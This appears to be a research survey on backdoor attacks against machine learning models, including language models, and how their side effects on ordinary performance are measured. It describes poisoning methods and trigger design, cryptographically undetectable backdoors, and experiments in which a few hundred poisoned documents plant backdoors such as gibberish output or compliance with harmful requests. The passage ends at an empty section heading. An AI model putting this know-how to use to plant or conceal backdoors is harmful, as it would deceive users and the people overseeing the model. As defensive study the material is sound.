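# Backdoor attacks on machine learning models and their side effects on general performance

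## What a backdoor is and how its side effects are measured

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word in a sentence or a sticker in a photograph. An attacker plants it during training or by altering the finished model. The model should work as before on inputs without the trigger, but planting the backdoor may also affect how it handles them. Any change in the model other than the one the attacker wanted is a side effect. Side effects are harder to measure than whether the backdoor works.

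A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. BERT, a language model that appears in many of the early experiments, has 110 million of them. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model a broad command of language. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as sorting reviews or following instructions. Every task uses the same weights, so changing them for one task can affect the others. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during later training "forgetting".

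### A classifier that answers "negative"

A sentiment classifier is a model that reads a film review and answers "positive" or "negative". *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard example in which the trigger is the meaningless word "cf", and the model answers "negative" to any text that contains it, however positive the text is. That answer is the target behaviour, and sentiment classification is the target task. Any other task someone might test the model on is an auxiliary task.

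The usual way to plant such a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. The attacker inserts the word into some of the reviews and labels those reviews negative. Training then looks for weights θ that keep this sum small on average:

L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x*; θ), y_b)

Here f is the model and L measures how wrong an answer is. In the first term, x is an ordinary review and y is its true label. In the second, x* is a review with the trigger and y_b is the label the attacker wants. If M of the N training examples are poisoned, the poisoning rate is M/N, so 100 poisoned reviews among 10,000 give a rate of 1%. Some attackers use clean-label attacks, which *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) defines as attacks that put the trigger into examples whose labels stay correct.

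The two terms need not conflict much. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) analyzed logistic regression, a very simple classifier, and concluded that a small change to the weights is enough to plant a backdoor when the trigger is strong and uses a feature that hardly varies in normal data, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word like "cf".

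In models that write text, the target behaviour can be almost anything. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models with eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. One switches the output to French, another makes the model write a fixed sentence, and another puts everything in capitals.

### BadNets

Research on backdoors in neural networks dates from 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines the risks when a user pays someone else to train a network. The user sends the trainer the network's design and the training data, gets back a set of weights, and tests them on examples the trainer has never seen. The user accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches a target, a*. A dishonest trainer therefore has to reach a* and also make the network misbehave on inputs that contain a trigger. Because the user fixed the design, the trainer can't add a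 second network to detect the trigger and has to use the same weights for both detection and the ordinary task.

On handwritten digits, the backdoor barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

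The better-known experiment used American traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network read 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports that ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%. That is right for the yellow square, but with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the average fell to 87.1%. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, but most of that loss doesn't show in the average because accuracy on the other signs changed little.

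### Three points of entry

An attacker who poisons the original training data needs a way to get examples into the dataset, but doesn't need access to the model or control over how the developer trains it. Abad and colleagues give the example of someone who puts stickers on stop signs, hoping that images of the altered signs end up in a training set.

Attackers can also insert a backdoor during fine-tuning, and according to Zhao and colleagues they often do. They either add poisoned examples to somebody else's fine-tuning set, or fine-tune a copy of a model on poisoned data and share it. The second method requires the model's weights, some computing power and usually task-specific data, meaning examples from the target task or one very similar to it.

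In weight editing, the attacker changes chosen parameters directly, with little or no further training. The attacker needs the weights and a way to get the altered copy to users, but not the original training data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports success rates of at least 96% with an accuracy loss under 3%, using only 50 to 250 samples. The attacker in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) has no ordinary data and can edit only the network's last layer.

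The route also affects how well an attacker can limit side effects. An attacker who holds the weights can test the altered model and try again before releasing it, while one who only supplies data usually can't.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Nearly every experiment on backdoors reports two numbers:

Clean accuracy = correct answers on target-task inputs without the trigger ÷ all such inputs tested

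Attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears ÷ all triggered inputs tested

In an invented example, a classifier that labels 9,200 of 10,000 ordinary reviews correctly has a clean accuracy of 92%. If it labels 980 of 1,000 positive reviews "negative" after someone adds the trigger "cf", the attack success rate is 98%. The second test should use positive reviews because a classifier without a backdoor would label negative reviews "negative" with or without the trigger. For tasks such as translation and summarising, which have no single right answer, researchers use other scores, often ones that measure overlap with a reference text.

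### Four kinds of side effect

The most obvious side effect of a backdoor is lower clean accuracy, which the user in *BadNets* checks for. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2021 that backdoor studies usually used clean accuracy to measure side effects on ordinary data.

A backdoor can also make a model worse at tasks the attack doesn't target. This hardly matters for a small classifier that does one job, but a general-purpose language model also translates, writes code and answers questions about history. Testing it on film reviews doesn't measure those abilities, so researchers also use benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, which together give a rough picture of general ability.

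A backdoored model can also produce abnormal output when the trigger appears in a task the attacker didn't plan for. Suppose someone fine-tunes the backdoored sentiment model to sort news by topic, and a news item contains the trigger "cf". Abnormal output in this case is called a backdoor complication. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) observed that models tended to put triggered inputs into a single class.

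Finally, the model may give changed answers on individual inputs while its average stays where it was. An invented example makes this concrete. A classifier answers 10,000 test inputs before and after an attacker plants a backdoor, and none of the inputs contains the trigger:

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 8,800 | 200 |
| Wrong before the attack | 200 | 800 |

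Accuracy is 90% both times, but 200 answers have gone from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right, so 400 answers, or 4% of the total, differ. Accuracy doesn't change because the gains and losses cancel out. The losses can also be concentrated in one kind of input. If all 200 were among the 1,000 horror films in the test, and none of the gains were, accuracy on horror films would have dropped by 20 percentage points while overall accuracy stayed the same.

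### Changed answers in real models

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) measured this for actual backdoors in *Neural Network Surgery*. They took a BERT classifier for IMDB film reviews and trained it to answer "positive" to negative reviews containing "cf". The attack succeeded every time, and clean accuracy fell from 93.59% to 93.26%. They also computed a consistency score, C, which is the Pearson correlation between the original and backdoored models' scores on the same inputs. C is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly. It was 0.697 on IMDB and 0.511 on SST-2, another sentiment dataset.

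Those correlations make the change look larger than it is. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and both models have accuracy a, then the share of answers that change between right and wrong is 2a(1 − a)(1 − C), where C is the consistency score (0.78 in the invented example above). The formula gives a little under 4% of reviews for the IMDB classifier and about 8% for SST-2. The IMDB figure is more than ten times the drop in accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model has changed, though most of its answers stay the same.

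The way the attacker changes the model has a large effect on consistency. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only 1,000 of BERT's 110 million parameters to change, consistency on IMDB rose to 0.941 and the backdoor still worked every time. More than half of the changed parameters belonged to the model's internal representation of "cf", which the model rarely uses when it processes ordinary reviews.

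The best explanation for why a disturbance repairs about as many answers as it breaks comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which studied compression rather than attacks. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, for instance by storing its weights less precisely. Across six compression methods, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. The paper calls these changes flips.

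The explanation lies in the gap between the probability a model gives its top answer and the probability it gives the runner-up. This gap tends to be narrow when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance is enough to swap the two. In one 70-billion-parameter model, heavy compression changed 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 5.0% of the right ones. On a four-option question, a changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three chance of being right, or somewhat better, so gains from the smaller pool of wrong answers roughly offset losses from the larger pool of right ones. Even so, Dutta and colleagues found that models with many of these flips between right and wrong did markedly worse in a test of written dialogue. Planting a backdoor also disturbs the weights, so the same mechanism probably operates there, although an attacker's disturbance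 is targeted, unlike that of compression.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), also on compression, counts gains and losses separately. This is worth doing for backdoors too, because a user who loses 200 right answers may not think 200 different ones make up for them.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern in current models such as GPT-5.5, where irrelevant context flipped individual answers in ways the aggregate accuracy didn't show. It also measured how repeatable the changes on each question were by randomly splitting the measurements into halves and correlating them. For GPT-5.5 the correlation was 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.35 on HLE, another difficult exam. Some flips are evidently a stable property of the question and others are noise, and a single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish them.

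### Why attackers want few side effects

A backdoor is useful to the attacker only if someone uses the model. Gu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. An ordinary validation test would expose that damage, and people would probably not deploy the model. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues list "non-destructiveness" among the requirements for a viable backdoor, meaning that the model's performance on clean inputs stays close to that of an uncompromised model.

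This incentive applies only to what users test. An attacker who expects them to check clean accuracy has good reason to preserve it, but much less reason to preserve translation from Finnish or the pattern of individual answers.

Making a backdoor stronger can also make it easier to notice. In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored American network to recognize Swedish traffic signs, as a user who downloaded it might. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. Amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger lowered accuracy on triggered signs to as low as 30.8%, which is what the attacker wants, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 59.4%.

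### Why the comparison needs a matched clean model

A side effect is a difference between the backdoored model and a second model, so the measurement depends on which second model is used. Comparing the backdoored model with the original, before the attack, shows how far the model users received departs from the one they expected. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backdoor, because fine-tuning changes a model even when every example is clean. Isolating it requires a matched clean model, trained in the same way on the same data without the poison.

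Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model scores 70 on a benchmark of general ability. After fine-tuning, a matched clean model scores 66 and the backdoored model scores 65. Fine-tuning accounts for four of the five lost points and the backdoor for one. Without the matched clean model, a researcher would attribute all five points to the backdoor. The original model's score is also needed to show the four points that users lose to fine-tuning.

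Triggered inputs need the same control, because a sticker changes a sign's appearance and can lower accuracy even without a backdoor. In *BadNets*, the honest American network dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% on stickered signs, while the backdoored one dropped to 1.3%, so we can safely attribute most of that drop to the backdoor. The difference was smaller on Swedish signs, where accuracy with the trigger present fell by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and 2.5 points in the honest one. On Swedish warning signs alone, the falls were 22.6 and 17.3 points, so most of the apparent damage in that category would have happened without the backdoor. The backdoored network also beat the honest one by 2.2 points on ordinary Swedish signs, which is presumably luck and gives some idea of how much two training runs can differ.

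The control matters even more when measuring changed answers on individual inputs, because two clean networks that start from different random weights will also disagree on some inputs. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, by Zhang and colleagues, compared backdoored image classifiers with an original clean model whose accuracy was 94.72%. A backdoored network that started from the original's weights reached 94.79% accuracy and a consistency with the original of 0.739. One that started from random weights had nearly the same accuracy, 94.74%, but its consistency with the original was only 0.547. That lower figure reflects both the poison and the new starting weights. Separating the two effects requires a clean network trained from the same random weights, and preferably several, to show how much clean training runs disagree with one another.

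## What theory says about hiding a backdoor at no cost

Most of the backdoors in the traffic-sign and film-review experiments caused little loss of ordinary accuracy. Theorists have asked whether the loss can be exactly zero, and what must be true of the model and the data for that to happen. Their proofs mostly concern much simpler models than those used today, but they help explain where side effects come from.

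### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied classifiers that choose between two labels. The developer has a fixed family of classifiers, such as all the straight lines that could divide a set of points, and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. One classifier in the family, h*, gives every input its true label. The attacker adds training examples that carry a trigger and the wrong label. The trigger must leave the true label unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does.

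Their central quantity is memorization capacity, which measures how much room the family has for extra rules that ordinary data never tests. Take k sets of inputs that don't overlap, and give each set a label. The family can memorize these sets on top of h* if, for every possible combination of labels, it contains a classifier that meets two conditions:

- it gives every input in a set that set's label
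- it agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. It can't exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way.

To apply this to backdoors, Manoj and Blum counted only sets that an attacker could produce by adding a trigger to ordinary inputs. They proved that a poisoning attack can succeed if this capacity is at least one, but not if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. The number of poisoned examples in their proof depends on the VC dimension and the failure rate the attacker will tolerate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. Experiments on language models, described in the next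 section, also found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough. The formula in the proof can't usefully predict that number, because the VC dimension of a large network is far too big.

The impossibility half of the theorem shows that if the capacity is zero, any classifier in the family that gives the attacker's label to every triggered input must get some ordinary inputs wrong. But there may be very few of these errors, and the theorem assumes a developer who can reach zero training error. Real developers usually accept some errors, so they could also accept a backdoored classifier that makes slightly more.

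### A direction that ordinary data never uses

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The classifier outputs "positive" if the score is zero or more. Suppose the features are the pixels of a handwritten digit, and the last pixel, in a corner, is black in every ordinary image. Its value x_d is 0 in these images, so the weight w_d has no effect on them, whatever its size.

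An attacker can use that weight to plant a backdoor. If ordinary scores lie between −5 and 5 and poisoning has raised w_d to 10, setting the corner pixel to 1 adds 10 to the score, so every triggered image scores at least 5 and the classifier answers "positive". Its answer on every ordinary image stays the same, and so does its clean accuracy.

More generally, if the data occupy s of the d dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum showed that a random direction works with high probability when d is large enough compared with s, because most of a random direction then lies outside the space the data occupy.

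The opposite case is a linear classifier whose ordinary data fill the whole input space. Moving its boundary to change the answer on triggered inputs also changes the answer on some ordinary ones, and Manoj and Blum proved that the capacity is zero under mild conditions. More flexible families can have nonzero capacity even when the data leave no gaps. A classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 that can switch its answer many times can give a different answer at a few isolated points, which random data will almost never include.

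Even a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact can be detectable during training. The margin of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. If the trigger moves inputs by no more than the margin that clean data allow, the poisoned examples are close to ordinary inputs with the opposite label. No linear classifier can then separate the poisoned examples from those inputs and keep the full margin. If a developer knows what margin to expect and requires it, training will fail once the data contain enough poisoned examples.

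The theorem guarantees unchanged answers only on its own data distribution, which is a serious limit for a general-purpose model. The word "cf" is meaningless in a film review, but scholars use it as an abbreviation for "compare". A direction that film reviews don't use may therefore be used in academic prose, where the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's answers stay the same. Manoj and Blum also assume two classes and error-free labels, neither of which describes the training of a language model.

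### One poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, even if the attacker has never seen the training data. The attacker does need to know the number of clean examples n, a limit R on their length as vectors, the model's design, the training method and its settings, and a limit B on the size of the model's outputs.

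For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction and places one example, x_p, at a distance r along it, with the label "positive". A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given example, so the clean data offer little resistance to whatever the model learns along it. Let τ be a limit on the cosine of the angle between x_p and any clean example. The clean examples together can then push back with a strength of at most nτRr, while the poisoned example pulls with a strength of r². The poison wins if

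r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where C sets how heavily training penalizes errors. The trained classifier then gives x_p a score of at least 1. The trigger adds B copies of x_p to an input, which raises its score by at least B. No ordinary score is below −B, so every triggered input ends up at zero or above, and the classifier answers "positive".

A similar result holds for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The attacker can make the model output one chosen value exactly, but has to query the trained model to set the trigger's strength for each input.

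The 2026 revision also covers ReLU networks with two or more layers. Units in these simple networks pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The proof requires very wide layers, weights that stay fairly close to their random starting values, and an idealized, continuous form of training. The attacker must also know how quickly the network's output changes near the poisoned example.

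The effect on the ordinary task depends on the direction. If clean data have no component in that direction, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as a model trained without the poison. The training problem then splits into two independent parts, one for the clean data and one for x_p, and only the first affects clean inputs. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a feature that was zero in every clean example. On 100 test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions matched to two decimal places.

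If clean data do use the direction, the guarantee is much weaker:

risk on clean data ≤ risk on poisoned data ÷ (1 − 1/n)

Risk here is the expected gap between the trained model and the best possible one. With 1,000 examples, the division raises the right-hand side by only 0.1%. But both sides refer to the poisoned model, so the inequality doesn't show that this model is as good as a matched clean one. If the poison made training go badly, both risks could be large and the inequality would still hold. The inequality also averages over randomly drawn training sets, about 37% of which would contain no poison.

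The experiments covered seven datasets, including spam detection, photographs and medical voice recordings. In the classification tasks, the backdoor worked on every triggered input. In their introduction, Peinemann and colleagues report no observable loss on the ordinary task, but in their results they acknowledge "a modest drop" in some cases. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a backdoor causes no such loss when it uses an unused direction in a linear model, and that the loss elsewhere is usually small.

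The poisoned example may also be easy to spot. By a rough calculation from the formula, a linear classifier with 784 features and 1,000 training examples would need a poisoned example about 140 times as long as the longest ordinary one. In practice, much shorter ones worked, and on three of the seven datasets the poisoned example was no longer than the longest ordinary one. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately left detection out of their analysis. They also assume the attacker can move an input any distance in any direction, which is possible with numerical features but not with text made of words.

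### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a more powerful attacker in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). As in *BadNets*, the attacker is a company that trains a model for a client. In their example, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications. The company could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few minor digits in an application so that the bank's model always approves it.

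The definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier, with a dishonest one, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling which procedure produced a given classifier. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem's size.

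The definition has two versions. In black-box undetectability, the client can only submit inputs and see the answers. In white-box undetectability, the client can also read every weight and the training data.

Either version implies that the backdoor preserves accuracy. Measuring accuracy on a test set is an efficient algorithm, so if backdoored classifiers scored noticeably lower, the test would detect them. The same reasoning applies to any other side effect that a client could measure efficiently, such as lower accuracy on one group of loan applicants. But the comparison is with honest training in general, so a backdoored classifier may still disagree with the particular model that an honest run would have produced, just as two honest runs disagree with each other.

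### Signatures and secret randomness

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the answer stays the same.

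An ordinary input has almost no chance of containing a valid signature. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can read the weights. This is a much stronger guarantee than equal accuracy. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as much of modern cryptography does. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature checker, so the backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense, and a client who examines the network could find it.

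The second construction hides the backdoor from clients who can read the weights. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which computes

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The method draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker uses the prescribed training procedure and data, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input x reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. Distinguishing the attacker's distribution from the usual one would require solving lattice problems, which involve high-dimensional grids and which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

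Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The attacker gives the random weights slightly more spread along a secret direction that involves only a few features. Detecting this is as hard as the planted clique problem, which is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. A detector's advantage over guessing shrinks toward zero more slowly than cryptographers normally require, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than usual.

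These white-box results cover networks whose first layer stays random, whereas developers train every layer of a modern network. Whether these backdoors would survive further training is an open question. The signature backdoor can survive it, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change it. But a client who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no improvement and would have reason to investigate.

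The proofs also assume that the client doesn't control the random numbers. If the client supplies them and can verify that the company used them in the prescribed training, the second construction no longer works.

### Attackers who can only poison data

An attacker who can only add examples to a dataset doesn't control the random numbers or the weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard for the defender to find. A trigger rule determines which inputs activate the backdoor, and it may be more complicated than the presence of one word.

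In the proof, poisoning teaches the model the trigger rule through labeled examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training process and learn the rule about as accurately as the backdoored model follows it. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret-key trigger rule. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

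The defender in this proof has full access to the model and a representative set of inputs marked as triggered or untriggered. Getting such a set may be the hardest part in practice. The result is about recovering the trigger rule and doesn't settle whether a defender can detect that a backdoor exists or remove it. It also doesn't limit side effects on other tasks, because the attacker's success criterion requires the backdoor to stay inactive only on untriggered inputs from the distribution the attacker chose for training.

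### Modern image classifiers

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, adapted the ReLU construction to two widely used image classifiers, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer (ViT). They added a layer just before the output and trained the whole network normally. They found the direction in that layer that best separates two classes, such as ships and trucks, and increased the spread of the layer's weights along it. They then merged the layer into the output layer, which restored the network's usual design. They also computed a faint image pattern that pushes the network toward classifying ships as trucks.

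The models' clean accuracy before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs, was as follows. Each dataset has two backdoors, each with a different pair of classes.

| Dataset | ResNet18 before | ResNet18 after | ViT before | ViT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 98% | 98%, 97% | 99% | 99%, 99% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 94% | 89%, 91% | 95% | 94%, 94% |
| Skin lesions | 77% | 71%, 73% | 75% | 76%, 76% |
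| Tissue samples | 93% | 84%, 87% | 94% | 94%, 91% |

ViT lost about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, while ResNet18 lost about 4 on average and 9 in the worst case. Eggen and colleagues call the loss negligible, which is fair for ViT but not for ResNet18. A drop from 93% to 84% would fail the cryptographic definition, since a client who knew what accuracy to expect from ResNet18 would notice it. Part of the loss may arise because Eggen and colleagues used a direction that the model needs for telling ordinary images apart, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues used a random one.

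The attack success rates were between 85% and 100%, but the image pattern often made the clean models misclassify images too. For one pair of blood cell types, the clean ViT misclassified 0% of the images with the pattern, and the backdoored one misclassified 89%. For cars and trucks, the rates were 91% and 95%, so the backdoor made little difference.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can identify their backdoor, because trained weights have no known distribution to compare it with and already contain many strong patterns. They also describe a preprint by Choudhary and colleagues (2026) that offers a proof of undetectability for backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers. But that proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added, so it doesn't show that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from the original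 itself.

The conjecture also assumes that the client has no clean model for comparison. That is reasonable when a company trains a model to order, but less so when an attacker alters a public model and shares the copy, since the client can often download the original and compare the weights. Eggen and colleagues' edit would then be easy to find because it changes only the output layer.

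## Experiments that poison a model's original training data

When an attacker poisons the original training data, the model learns the backdoor while it learns everything else, so there is no earlier clean copy to compare it with. Measuring side effects therefore requires training a matched clean model from scratch, which is expensive for a large language model, and the largest of these experiments did not include one.

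### How a model learns the poison and the main task together

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out which change to the weights would reduce the error on each one, and averages those changes. If a share ρ of the batch is poisoned, the result is

step = (1 − ρ) × (average change from clean examples) + ρ × (average change from poisoned examples)

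Even when ρ is 1% or less, the clean examples rarely counteract the poisoned ones, because they don't contain the trigger. The poisoned examples all push the model's response to the trigger in the same direction, so their small effects add up. Once the model has learned the target behaviour, its error on poisoned examples is low and they cause little further change, while the clean examples continue to shape the rest of the model.

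If this account is right, damage should appear first on inputs that resemble the trigger, and further training on clean data should repair it. An experiment described below found both effects.

### Altered labels and correct labels

*BadNets* altered the labels of the traffic signs it poisoned. In this kind of attack, the trigger is the only feature that explains why a stop sign is labeled "speed limit", so the model has to rely on it. The weakness is that anyone who looks at the image can see the label is wrong.

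*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, avoid this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. But a model can learn to classify those images by their ordinary content, with little reliance on the trigger. Attackers therefore also distort the images so that their content is harder to learn from than the trigger.

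Xiang and colleagues measured how much of an image's ordinary content survives a trigger by adding the trigger and recording a clean model's confidence in the correct class. On one dataset, confidence was 0.33 for photographs and 0.45 for images from an image generator, which may be why existing attacks work less well on generated images. Their method plants the trigger inside the generator, which lowered confidence on generated images to 0.38. They report that it raised attack success by 46.43% on average across several datasets, with almost no reduction in clean accuracy. Backdoor attacks on image classifiers usually achieve high success with little loss of accuracy.

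The two kinds of poison could still have different side effects. Poison with altered labels adds false information about the classes the images came from. Poison with correct labels replaces good examples of one class with distorted ones, so any drop in accuracy should mainly affect that class, and an average over all classes could hide it.

A language model's pre-training data has no separate labels. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so the text after the trigger acts as the label. Most attacks on pre-training put the trigger and the target behaviour in the same document, much as an altered-label attack on images pairs the trigger with the target label.

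### The first pre-training experiments

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) was the first study of whether poisoned pre-training data could compromise a finished chatbot. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them further as chatbots. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, and a third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's answers on chosen topics, such as which brand of printer is better.

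The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The backdoor for harmful requests didn't make the chatbots measurably less safe, but as a side effect, they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

Zhang and colleagues trained unpoisoned models for comparison. Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor produced gibberish no more often than the unpoisoned ones. This is a coarse test, since a model can lose much of its knowledge and still write fluently. They also ran eight benchmarks of science questions, common sense and reading, and found no "significant differences" for poisoned models, but they published scores only for the unpoisoned ones, so readers can't tell how close the two were. The unpoisoned models averaged between 47% and 51%, and several scores were close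 to chance.

### 250 documents at every size

Poisoning 0.1% of a very large dataset takes a great deal of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned text as the dataset grows.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models at each level, making 72 in total.

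The backdoor was again meant to make the models produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the results. Random text scores very high, and an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

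The poisoning rate follows from simple arithmetic:

poisoning rate = poisoned documents × tokens per document ÷ training tokens

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. This total stays fixed while the training data grow in proportion to the model, so doubling the model's size halves the poisoning rate. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used.

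| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The required number of poisoned documents may not be exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the true minimum could have risen from just over 100 in the smallest model to just under 250 in the largest. That increase would still be small compared with the growth in clean data, which was more than twentyfold.

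### What else affects the number

To test other factors with less computation, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, a public 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. This backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the number needed. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference, since about four fully poisoned batches were enough whether they came a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway or near the end.

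Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one set of runs, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how much poison the attack needed. In another set, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these German runs:

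attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an attack on a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The formula is not suitable for predicting the number itself, because it gives 32 to 37 for 80% success, well below what the runs needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation.

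Other training choices mattered more than dataset size. Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90. In the Llama runs, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data, and mostly failed when all placed at the beginning because of the clean training that followed.

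### Ordinary performance in the same experiments

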